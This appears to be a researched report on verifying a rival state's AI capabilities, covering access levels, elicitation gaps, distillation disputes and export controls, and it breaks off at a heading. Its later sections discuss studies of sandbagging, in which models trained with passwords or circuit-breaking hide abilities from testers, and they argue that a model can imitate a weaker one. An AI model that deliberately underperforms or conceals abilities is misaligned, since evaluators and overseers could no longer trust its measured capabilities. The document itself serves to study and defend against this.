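# Verifying a rival state's AI model capabilities without full access

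## What one state needs to know about another's AI model

Verifying a rival state's AI capabilities means finding out, from outside and with limited help, what its AI models can do. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, defines verification more broadly as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another. The scientists judge that outsiders can check some things now or in the near future, such as how much computing power a developer uses and where it is located. Many properties of the models themselves are hard to verify even for the people who built them. People can observe an ability only by giving the model a task and watching the result.

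Suppose that states A and B have agreed on a limit for AI models that can attack computer systems: neither may deploy a model that can exploit more than half of a given class of software flaws without human help. A finishes a new model and declares it below the limit. B must decide whether to believe A, perhaps with the help of a few supervised test sessions or a version that A has released to the public. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls a party in A's position the Prover and a party in B's position the Verifier, terms taken from computer security. The Prover tries to show that it complies, and may be lying.

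### Models, weights and tests

A model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. During training, the developer runs very large quantities of text and other data through the program and adjusts its weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that determine how an input becomes an output. Whoever holds the weights can run, modify and examine the model. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training uses. According to the UN board's brief, the training compute of frontier systems, the most advanced general-purpose models, has roughly doubled every six months for a decade.

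A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights on its own machines and sells the use of the model through an API (application programming interface). The customer's software sends a request and receives the model's reply, but the customer learns little about how the reply was produced. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. A foreign tester can run an open-weight model in private for as long as the budget lasts, but reaches a closed one through an account that the developer can watch, restrict or cancel.

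Testers measure models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A cyber benchmark might consist of several hundred programs, each with a known flaw, and the score would be the share of flaws the model exploits. That share depends on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and computing budget that a tester uses to try to bring out the model's best performance. Capability here therefore means what a model can do on a defined kind of task with stated tools, budget and prompting.

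A little notation helps with what follows. Let *E* be the elicited capability, the performance that a given test actually brought out, and *L* the latent capability, the best performance that the model could reach with better elicitation within a stated budget. The elicitation gap is the difference:

*G* = *L* − *E*

*G* cannot be negative, because the best set-up within the budget does at least as well as the one the tester chose. The tester observes *E*, but most of what a government wants to know concerns *L*.

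### Why a state wants to know

Military and cyber planners want to know what they may have to defend against. If A's model can find and exploit unknown flaws in the software that runs B's power stations, B has to repair that software faster and may have to disconnect some of it. Even incomplete knowledge of the model's abilities is useful to these planners. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that defences must at least cover the abilities a model has demonstrated, and must go further by a margin that nobody can state with confidence.

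A government also needs to estimate how far a rival's models trail its own to judge whether export controls slow the rival down. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to more than a dozen countries, and that members of both parties in Congress pressed for stricter controls in November 2026. Baker and colleagues add that if Washington could verify what foreign buyers do with American chips, it could replace some country-wide bans with narrower rules.

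A state's beliefs about a rival also influence how fast it decides to develop AI. Baker and colleagues describe American legislators and the Chinese government both retreating from more ambitious AI safety proposals amid worries about falling behind. Overestimating the rival's models would strengthen the argument for retreating, whereas a sound estimate might weaken it. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect that tests of each other's models could calm a race by building trust that everyone is keeping to an agreement to move slowly. They also think such tests track progress more directly than limits on training compute do.

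Under an agreement like the one between A and B, each state wants evidence that the other is holding back too, because a state that restrains itself alone may weaken its own industry and still face dangers from the other's systems. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues more broadly that deterrence, assurance and arms control all depend on credible information.

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models. Its mandate covers the capabilities of both American and "adversary" systems, according to NIST's page for the center under its new name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It has assessed models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests leading systems before and after their release, on a budget about eight times CAISI's $10 million a year, according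 to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

### Three questions

Discussions of a rival's AI often run together three questions that call for different evidence.

Answering "Can it do X?" requires a demonstration. If B's testers watch A's model break into a test machine, they know that it can break into that machine, but they have to judge how far the result generalises. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a model that answers 60% of the cybersecurity questions in a standard set. One can predict a similar score on other questions from the same set, but the model could perform considerably better on real targets, which do not come from a standard set.

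A's declaration states whether its model is unable to do X. Safety researchers call the reasoning behind a claim of inability an inability argument. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) defines this as an argument that aims to prove that a model could not perform a dangerous action even if it had sufficient motivation and nothing else stood in its way. Using test results as evidence therefore assumes that the model was doing its best, and B has little reason to assume this when A trained the model and wants a low score.

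"How far ahead or behind is it?" compares two models, and usually ends in a capability lag, the time between one side's model reaching a level of performance and the other side's reaching it. This question has a trap of its own. B measures its own model with full access and its own engineers, and A's model through whatever A allows. Using the notation above, the lead that B measures is

*E*<sub>B</sub> − *E*<sub>A</sub> = (*L*<sub>B</sub> − *L*<sub>A</sub>) + (*G*<sub>A</sub> − *G*<sub>B</sub>)

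The first bracket is the true lead in latent capability. The second is an error that is positive whenever B brings out more of its own model's ability than of A's. B will then think it is further ahead than it is.

### Why success and failure weigh differently

One success shows an ability. A failure shows an inability only for the method that failed. Let *T* be the agreed limit. If B's testers get a score of *T* or more, then *L* is at least *T* and the matter is closed. If they get less, the model is below the limit only on condition that

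*G* < *T* − *E*

so everything depends on a quantity that B has not measured.

A test can greatly understate what a model can do. Barnett and Thiergart cite a 2024 case involving OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. In the original tests, the model exploited 5% of the buffer overflow flaws, a common class of memory error. Project Naptime then tested the same model with a different scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and feeds results back to it. The model exploited 71% of the flaws in a single attempt and 100% with several. If a treaty had set the limit at 50%, the original testers would have cleared the model. Barnett and Thiergart think later systems, trained to act on their own, may need less scaffolding, though they call this prediction very uncertain.

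Even for a single method, repeated failures only establish an upper bound on a model's success rate. If a model fails all 300 independent attempts, a tester can be 95% confident that its chance of success per attempt is below about 1%, since 0.99^300 is roughly 0.05. But a model with a 1% chance would almost certainly succeed at least once in a thousand attempts, and a state's cyber service could make that many. An agreement that limits a model's capabilities is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the number of attempts.

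Deliberate concealment makes B's task harder. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) gives a formal account of why. Suppose two programs differ in one line, so that only one has an exploitable flaw. A model that cannot tell them apart has to treat both alike, and a tester who knows the difference will notice this, given enough such pairs. A model that can tell them apart can still answer as though it could not. Replies can therefore establish that a model draws a distinction but, without the model's cooperation, not that it fails to draw one. The proofs assume that the model can carry out any imitation, whereas a real model trained to feign weakness may slip. They also concern only the drawing of distinctions, which a task requires but which does not guarantee success at it. Even so, if a model imitates a weaker one exactly, B cannot expose the imitation by asking more questions.

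AI companies face the same difficulty, although a company that submits its reasoning to review has less cause to mislead the reviewers than A has to mislead B. Up to 2024, companies relied mainly on inability arguments to make the case that their systems could not cause a catastrophe, according to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024). *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines one such case from Google DeepMind and presents a counter-argument that testing a model's behaviour without seeing its inner workings does not, on its own, give enough assurance for a high-stakes decision. In theory, an inability argument could rest on an understanding of those inner workings instead, but the UN board's scientists consider present techniques inadequate for proving anything about them to another party.

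### Five links

B can conclude that A is keeping to the limit only if B tested the right model, with adequate access and elicitation, on a test that nobody had compromised, and A has no better model hidden elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart list several of the same conditions for states that evaluate each other's models: confidence that the model is the one of interest, protection for both sides' secrets, and tests that measure what they should. They suggest that a state also use intelligence work to find out whether far more capable models are in use.

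In the example, the right model is the one that A's cyber service will run. A could present an earlier or weaker version. A mismatch need not mean bad faith, since Scher and Thiergart note that developers often modify a model after outside testers see it and before customers get it.

B's access to the model determines which tests it can run. Harack describes the usual arrangement as "black box", meaning that testers can ask the model questions and read its replies but cannot see its training data, algorithms or weights. If the model does not write an attack when asked, B may not be able to tell whether the model lacks the skill, the model has learned to refuse, or a filter blocked the request.

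B starts at the greatest disadvantage in elicitation. Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers could in principle rule out the risk of misuse if they are better than any attacker at drawing out a model's dangerous abilities. Companies can try to meet that condition by giving their testers privileges that attackers lack, such as fine-tuning or a version without safety training. Between states, the attacker has the privileges, because B fears misuse by A itself, which holds the weights, employs the people who trained the model and has more time than B's testers.

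A test loses its value once A knows the questions. Harack warns that a Prover with detailed knowledge of a test can "teach to the test", meeting its literal requirements while defeating its purpose. Under a capability limit, A benefits from a low score, so it could train the model to fail the known tasks while keeping the underlying skill. B also has a reason to keep the test secret, since a good test of attack skills may contain attack methods that B would rather not give to A.

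The other information would not matter if the rival state had a hidden model. Baker and colleagues observe that a state cannot learn about non-public deployments, such as cyber attacks, by checking public products. Scher and Thiergart think that some uses of a powerful model would be easy to spot through their economic or military effects, but that AI development and cyber operations might not be. The agreement between A and B concerns cyber operations.

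The number of links that matter depends on what B wants to conclude. If the model succeeds on a test, B needs to be sure only that it tested the right model and that the test was sound, because access and elicitation were evidently good enough. Concluding that this particular model falls below the limit requires every link except the one about hidden models, and concluding that A as a state is complying requires all five. If B were 90% sure of each link, and its doubts were independent, it would be only about 59% sure that A is complying (0.9 to the fifth power). But Baker and colleagues reason that a Prover who wants to avoid detection will attack whichever part of the regime is least likely to catch it, so the regime as a whole is about as strong as its weakest part. They note that small violations in several places can also add up.

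A must take part in nearly all of this, though very little of it depends on A being honest. Scher and Thiergart expect that trusted outside tests will almost certainly need the developer's participation. If A refused, B would have no measurement but could still learn something from the refusal. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear non-proliferation inspectors may presume that a state that will not cooperate has something to hide. A and B's agreement could also make refusal a violation.

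## What each level of access lets a foreign tester conclude

How much B can learn about A's model depends on the access that A grants, which can range from A's own report to a copy of the weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out the categories and the argument that later work on outside access takes up. The paper concerns auditors of AI companies, but most of its reasoning also applies to states.

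Outside testers usually get black-box access. Grey-box access adds some information about the model's inner workings, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words. With white-box access, auditors can see the weights and everything the model computes from them, and can fine-tune the model. Casper and colleagues also describe "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, source code, internal test results and other information about how the developer built the system.

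Some researchers argue that black-box tests can show that a problem exists but cannot rule one out. A model accepts far too many possible inputs to test them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. Without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, think black-box evaluation mostly amounts to asking a machine whether it is safe. That description is unfair to capability tests, in which the model has to complete a task, except when the foreign tester hopes to see the model fail.

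### The developer's report

With no access, B can still check A's published claims against each other and against A's earlier reports, and look for tests that A left out. Under a capability limit, an admission that a model scored above the limit would be credible, because A has no reason to invent it, but B could conclude little from a low score.

Chinese companies often publish no safety-test results for a foreign tester to read. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. It found published safety-test results for 31 of them, only nine of which had results available by launch. None of the nine companies had released a frontier text model with published tests for all three of cyber, biological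 and loss-of-control dangers. The companies may have run such tests privately. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers, some of which have published safety reports for major launches.

### Public products and ordinary APIs

Once A releases its model as a product, B can test it like any other customer. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a product's safeguards can hide how much the model could do, and that usage limits may leave the tester with too few attempts for a statistically sound result.

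Suppose B gives A's product 100 cyber tasks, and the product completes 30, fails 20 and refuses 50. The model's success rate could be anywhere from 30%, if it would have failed every refused task, to 80%, if it would have completed them all. The agreed limit of 50% falls within this range, so B cannot tell whether A has kept to it. Even this range assumes that B can see every refusal. If the product gives a worse answer or passes the request to a weaker model without notice, B will count a refusal as a failure and the upper figure will be too low.

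A company may choose, for commercial reasons, to sell a product that differs from its underlying model. In June 2026 the American company Anthropic offered one model in two versions. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes Fable 5 as the version for the general public, with safeguards, and Mythos 5 as the same model with some safeguards lifted, for a smaller group of customers. A foreign tester who could buy only Fable 5 would be measuring the model and its safeguards together.

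Usage limits also slow testing. If a subscription allowed 50 long tasks a day, the 300 attempts needed to put a 1% ceiling on the model's success rate at one task would take six days.

An API makes testing easier because B can automate its queries, attach its own scaffold and often choose how long the model reasons. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats timely API access, preferably with adjustable settings, as the minimum for an outside assessment. A could also give B more access than customers get without opening the model's internals. Charnock and colleagues list as options versions without safety training, versions with the filters switched off, and access to the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Reading this reasoning can help B tell a refusal or a weak attempt from a real limit. With all three, B can rule out the filters as the cause of a failure,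 but it still cannot tell whether better prompting or tools would have led to success.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) presents black-box access as the minimum needed for an audit and points out that it carries fewer risks than deeper access, works on any model regardless of its design, and shows how the system would behave in practice. The last advantage holds if B wants to know what criminals could do with A's public product. But A's cyber service can run the model without the filters, so testing the public product may not show what the service could do. Black-box access is also enough to prove a violation.

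Charnock and colleagues would likewise match access to the stakes. They think black-box access with minimal information might suit a minor update or a low-risk model, and grey-box access might suit a release with a significant jump in capability. White-box access with full information might suit cases where the decision to deploy depends on the result. Verifying a treaty limit resembles the last case, because both states would act on what the testers found.

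### Token probabilities and fine-tuning

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it gives every possible next token a probability. Some APIs return these probabilities. If the API also accepts text that B supplies, B can calculate how likely the model is to produce a particular answer without waiting for it to do so. For an answer made up of the tokens *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>n</sub>, the probability is a product:

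*P*(answer) = *P*(*x*<sub>1</sub>) × *P*(*x*<sub>2</sub> | *x*<sub>1</sub>) × … × *P*(*x*<sub>n</sub> | *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>n−1</sub>)

The probability that a model writes a particular text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. If a working attack command is 20 tokens long and the model gives each token a probability of one half, the model will write that command about once in a million attempts. The tester would need about a million queries to see the command once, but with access to the token probabilities, it can calculate the command's probability from a single query.

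B can use this method only if it already has a correct answer to score. The model might also succeed with other answers, so the result is only a lower bound on its success rate. The method suits short answers better than long tasks in which the model uses tools and reacts to what they return.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself. Developers try to train harmful abilities out of their models, but Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which further training on a few examples almost entirely undid the safety measures. A tester who can fine-tune is therefore less likely to mistake a learned refusal for a lack of skill. Charnock and colleagues say fine-tuning gives a more reliable upper bound on capability. B's result is still strictly a minimum, since someone else might train the model better, but the elicitation gap should be smaller. If A runs the fine-tuning service, it can reject B's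 training examples or train the model badly, and B may not be able to tell.

A has its own reason to withhold this level of access. Charnock and colleagues cite research showing that a tester can work out details of a model's size and architecture from the probabilities it returns.

### Supervised tests on the developer's premises

A could invite B's testers to a secure site where they could work with the weights but not take them away. Casper and colleagues compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. They also describe a remote version they call "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors run whatever procedures they like on the model through an API that stops them copying it. Under another proposal, auditors prepare their tests on a mock model they can fully access, then submit them to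 run on the real one. That would save B time on site.

Access to the internals allows tests that queries cannot replace. Testers can compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input or the weights would change the output, and use them to search directly for inputs that make the model misbehave. They can also examine activations, the intermediate values a model computes while processing an input. On Mahran's analysis, a model's replies cannot show that it fails to draw a distinction, but its activations could supply some evidence of this. If B trains a simple classifier on the activations and the classifier cannot separate programs with an exploitable flaw from programs without one, the model may not be representing the difference. Casper and colleagues make the same point using sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its user's opinions. If no classifier can detect a user's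 politics in the model's activations, the model is unlikely to be adapting its answers to them. They concede that such methods are imperfect. A classifier can also fail because it is too simple or because B trained it on too few examples.

Testers will probably have little time. Britain's AISI and Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests AI models, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. With three weeks or less, testers can usually find only obvious vulnerabilities, because they cannot build new tests or repeat failed ones. A's engineers may have had months with the model. The drawback of a longer visit is that the developer may change the model before releasing it.

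B would also be using A's computers, and would need a way to confirm that A had loaded the right model. Tlaie and Farrell call on-site evaluation the preferred format but say it is not currently feasible. The legal safeguards that Casper and colleagues borrow from financial auditing, such as confidentiality clauses and rules against conflicts of interest, work because a court or regulator can punish an auditor who breaks them. Neither A nor B has that power over the other's inspectors.

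### Downloaded weights

An open-weight release gives B white-box access without A's permission. B can fine-tune the model and inspect its activations, and A never sees B's test questions. For example, CAISI, a government agency, tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the agency downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers instead of querying Z.ai's API. It used a compressed version of the model because Z.ai appears to serve the same version to its users. To check its set-up for errors, it reproduced the results Z.ai had reported on two public benchmarks.

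The elicitation gap remains even when a tester holds the weights. On mathematics benchmarks, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. The agency left the model's trained refusals in place, although it notes that users can remove them from an open-weight model. A tester would need to go further to approach the model's latent capability, which would require skilled staff and a large computing budget.

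Unless Z.ai also shares its training data, a foreign tester cannot check whether the test questions were in it, and can only guard against contamination by using unpublished questions. Even so, a tester who holds the weights has most of the advantages that A's cyber service would have with the same model. For this model, B's uncertainty comes mainly from the limits of its own skill and budget.

### What American and Chinese testers can get

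The United States can test leading Chinese models with the deepest possible access, because several Chinese companies publish their models' weights. It also has good access to American closed models. For its capability tests, CAISI used versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 without the system-level safeguards that the public versions have. It left in place the refusals trained into both the American and the Chinese models. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites CAISI's and UK AISI's pre-release work as examples of unusually deep access, and notes that outside access generally depends on the developer's discretion. An American agency can make such arrangements with American companies much more easily than a Chinese one could.

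A Chinese tester can download American open-weight models, such as OpenAI's small GPT-oss-20b, but the strongest American models are closed. To assess those, it must rely on the developers' published reports and whatever access it can buy, probably through an intermediary. It would therefore face the filters that CAISI had switched off. CAISI's safeguard tests, which used the public versions of the American models, illustrate the difference. One counted how many steps a model would take towards building a software exploit before it refused or a filter stopped it. A Chinese tester with a customer account could hardly avoid measuring the same thing.

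The Chinese tester's results would therefore tend to understate American capability and distort any comparison with Chinese models. Suppose an American model could complete 70% of a set of cyber tasks at its best and a Chinese model 50%. If Chinese engineers got 45% from their own model and the filters held the American one to 45%, they would measure a tie when their model was 20 points behind. A government that believed this result might prepare too little for American cyber operations, in which the filters would not apply.

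The size of the error depends on the subject. Filters mainly target dangerous fields such as cyber attack and biology, so they should distort tests of mathematics or ordinary programming less. Tests in those subjects could even overstate the model's ability if the tester used published questions that the American developer had included in its training data. Writing new questions would partly fix this, but an American company would then hold a copy of them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company requires customer data from that model to be kept for 30 days.

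### Why developers and governments refuse access

A developer can sell query access to a model without handing over the weights. The main objection is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A company can ask a stronger model many questions, collect the answers and train its own model to reproduce them. AI researchers routinely use distillation for legitimate purposes, but American developers' terms of use forbid rivals to copy their models this way.

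In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026), the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models. The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. American companies restrict use of their models by region, but the agencies say the Chinese companies get around these blocks through "transfer stations", a grey market of intermediaries that pass on requests and hide where they come from.

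The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models they accuse DeepSeek of copying between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until September 2025. This mistake does not refute the general charge, which rests on the companies' patterns of use over almost two years.

The distillation charge matters for verification because a thorough capability test looks much like distillation. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the warning signs that the agencies give developers, including use around the clock without human pauses and new accounts that quickly reach their limits. An automated benchmark run would show both. It would also use many tokens. On some benchmarks, CAISI allowed up to a million tokens per task, with input tokens discounted, so 300 such tasks could use 300 million by that count.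 The chain of thought helps a tester tell refusal from inability, but the agencies say Chinese companies try to extract that too.

The agencies advise developers to alter their models' responses subtly when they suspect distillation. Help Net Security reports that the options include limiting how deeply the model reasons and switching suspected operators to less capable models without telling them. A Chinese tester using a transfer station could therefore receive weaker answers and record them as the best the American model could do. Successes would still prove that the model can do a task, but failures and comparisons would lose most of their value.

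Governments have another reason to refuse to provide a model without its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues warn that a malicious evaluator could use such a model to help carry out a cyber attack. They treat this as an extreme case among commercial auditors, but it is the obvious danger between A and B, because the version B could measure most accurately is also the one B's cyber service would most want.

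The US government showed that it was prepared to cut off foreign access altogether when, on 12 June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to ensure compliance. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards; distillation was not the stated reason. The company argued that the method had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

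The suspension lasted less than three weeks. About 100 American organisations regained Mythos 5 first, and the Commerce Department then lifted the controls, allowing Anthropic to begin restoring general access on 1 July, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The National Law Review calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model, and notes that it could reach requests sent through an API as well as direct logins. According to Anthropic, the order covered citizens of allies as well as rivals, even though UK AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. While the order was in force, a foreign inspector could not lawfully have tested either model, even under supervision at Anthropic's offices.

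## Why a test score can fall short of what a model can do

Even a tester who has a model's weights can try only some of the ways to get it to perform a task. Each of these ways, called an elicitation method, specifies the prompt, the tools, the scaffold, the number of tokens the model may use, the number of attempts that count and any fine-tuning. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, Britain's AI Security Institute advises evaluators to test models at the upper limit of their abilities, but says this is far from straightforward.

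### The gap as a formula

Let *S*(*m*) be the average score that A's model would get on the agreed kind of task with method *m*, and let *b* be a budget of computing power and staff time. The latent capability within that budget is the highest score that any affordable method would produce:

*L*(*b*) = max *S*(*m*), over all methods *m* that cost at most *b*

B's testers try only *k* of these methods, so the elicited capability is the best of a smaller set:

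*E* = max {*S*(*m*<sub>1</sub>), …, *S*(*m*<sub>k</sub>)}

The elicitation gap is then *G*(*b*) = *L*(*b*) − *E*. Trying another method can shrink the gap but never widen it. But B cannot list every possible method, so it does not know how much of the gap is left. Barnett and Thiergart say that testers have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out the best a model can do.

The testing budget matters as much as the methods. A's cyber service can probably spend more on its own model than visiting inspectors can, so a treaty that sets a limit without specifying a testing budget leaves *L* undefined.

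B also estimates each *S*(*m*) from a limited number of tasks. If it tries twenty methods and reports the highest score, part of that score is luck, so B should rerun the winning method on fresh tasks.

### Prompts, tools and scaffolds

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made an early attempt to measure how much such methods improve a model. They expressed each improvement as a "compute-equivalent gain". If a technique lets a model trained with compute *C* match an unaided model trained with compute *C*′, the gain is *C*′/*C*. For example, Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks, although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt gave a gain of more than 26 on one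 set of language tests, and asking a model to reason step by step gave a gain of more than 9 on many benchmarks.

Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Some required fine-tuning, which typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The estimates came from other researchers' published results, and Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single figure. Developers have since built step-by-step reasoning and tool use into their products, so testers now get much of this benefit without adding the techniques themselves.

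Scaffolds still make a large difference. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models through the same general-assistant tasks, such as browsing the web and reading files, with three scaffolds. One had the model alternate between reasoning and acting in a simple loop, another divided the work between a planner, an actor and a reviewer, and the third had the model write a plan before carrying it out. On the harder tasks, scores varied by 28 percentage points across scaffolds for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and by 6 for GPT-5.5.

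The 28-point figure leaves out runs that a software fault had spoiled, and it falls to 14 if those runs count as failures. The simple loop also came with a different set of tools, which may account for part of the difference. Starace, an independent researcher, switched off the models' extended reasoning to save money. But Starace also cites a forecasting study with a gap of similar size, in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of a set of software problems with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavy.

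On the harder tasks, Anthropic's most capable model gained the most from the structured scaffolds, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. The three-role scaffold helped Anthropic's models on those tasks but not Google's or OpenAI's. A state cannot fairly compare its own models with a rival's just by using the same scaffold for both, because a scaffold that suits one company's models may limit another's.

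### Tokens and attempts

A model that stops because it has used up its tokens looks the same in the results as one that cannot do the task. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, most of them at UK AISI, measured how much this matters by giving six frontier models far more tokens than usual. The average gains over the usual budget varied with the benchmark:

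| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Expanded budget | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

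The gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath test used only 12 problems. The figures for the two programming benchmarks are low partly because the usual budgets are already generous.

The most relevant result for a limit on cyber attacks comes from a separate set of 71 hacking challenges. All ten models that UK AISI ran on them were still improving when they reached the cap of 50 million tokens per attempt, so the scores do not show where performance would level off.

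McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models usually get more out of large budgets, both by solving harder tasks and by solving them more reliably. A test with a fixed budget may therefore understate each new generation's capabilities by more than the last. If B measured A's models this way every year, it could wrongly conclude that A's progress was slowing.

Allowing a model to submit several answers instead of one raised scores on every benchmark in the main experiment, by 6 to 17 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25 points when the model learned after each one whether it was right, and 9 points when it did not. A state hacker usually learns whether an exploit has worked, so the test with feedback is probably more realistic for cyber tasks. The test without feedback can overstate how useful the model's answers are, because McFadyen and colleagues gave credit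 if any answer was correct, even though a user might not have known which one to pick. Scores on most benchmarks fell when the researchers counted only the first or last answer.

*Frontier Lag* (2026) concludes that a claim about a model's capabilities made without describing how they were elicited is only a claim about one way of testing the model.

### Models trained to hide an ability

Unlike A, none of the developers in these tests wanted their models to score low. Strategic underperformance on a test is called sandbagging, and researchers study it by making models that deliberately hide an ability and then checking which techniques recover it.

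*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) describes models trained to perform a task well only when the prompt contains a password, and otherwise to answer like a much weaker model. In the paper's terms, a model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers to a representative set of inputs, and possesses the capability if it exhibits it with some reasonable prompt. A prompt that supplies the ability itself, such as a dictionary for a translation task, does not count. A password-locked model therefore possesses an ability that it does not exhibit without the password. Because the researchers know the password, they can check how much of the ability a tester without it has recovered.

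When researchers trained models to hide abilities unless given a password, fine-tuning recovered most of the hidden performance. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single correct example was often enough. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each short answer carries little information. Training on one subject often unlocked others, even when each had a different password.

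When the examples came from a weaker model, the locked model often stayed well below its real level however many it saw. Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no examples and rewards the model for correct answers. It worked for coding but much less well for mathematics, where the locked model's visible answers were so poor that there was little to reward. The need for good examples is a problem for B if A's model is better at finding software flaws than B's own experts, because B would have none to train it on.

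In their 2024 experiments, Greenblatt and colleagues did not try to imitate a developer determined to defeat testers. They made no special effort to make their models resist clever prompts, and they note that a developer hiding an ability might also try to make fine-tuning less effective.

Later work used models that were harder to unlock. For *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues made password-locked models and also "circuit-broken" ones, which hide the ability through a different kind of training. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, tested several elicitation methods on four of these models. The "instruct" versions had been through the extra training that teaches a model to follow instructions, and the "base" versions had not. The percentages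 of correct answers were:

| Method | Access needed | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples in the prompt | Queries | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| Writing the start of the model's answer | Queries, if the API allows it | 57 | 50 | 61 | 25 |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | Fine-tuning | 28 | 18 | 58 | 29 |
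| Adjusting selected internal components | Weights | 52 | 52 | 57 | 39 |

No method was best throughout. Simple prompting did better than fine-tuning on the password-locked models, the reverse of what the 2024 results might suggest, possibly because the training examples were multiple-choice questions, for which Greenblatt and colleagues had needed hundreds of examples. Every method did poorly on the circuit-broken instruct model, and the best one required access to the weights. Niyigaba and colleagues developed that method, which looks for the parts of the network whose activity changes most when the model underperforms, then trains adjustments to only those parts.

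Mahran predicts that adding random noise to a concealing model's weights should bring back its honest answers, though less on tasks that need more processing. The evidence is mixed. When Niyigaba and colleagues instructed four ordinary models to underperform, noise recovered much of the lost performance on a general-knowledge test in two of them. It recovered little in the password-locked models and almost nothing in the circuit-broken ones.

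### The auditing games

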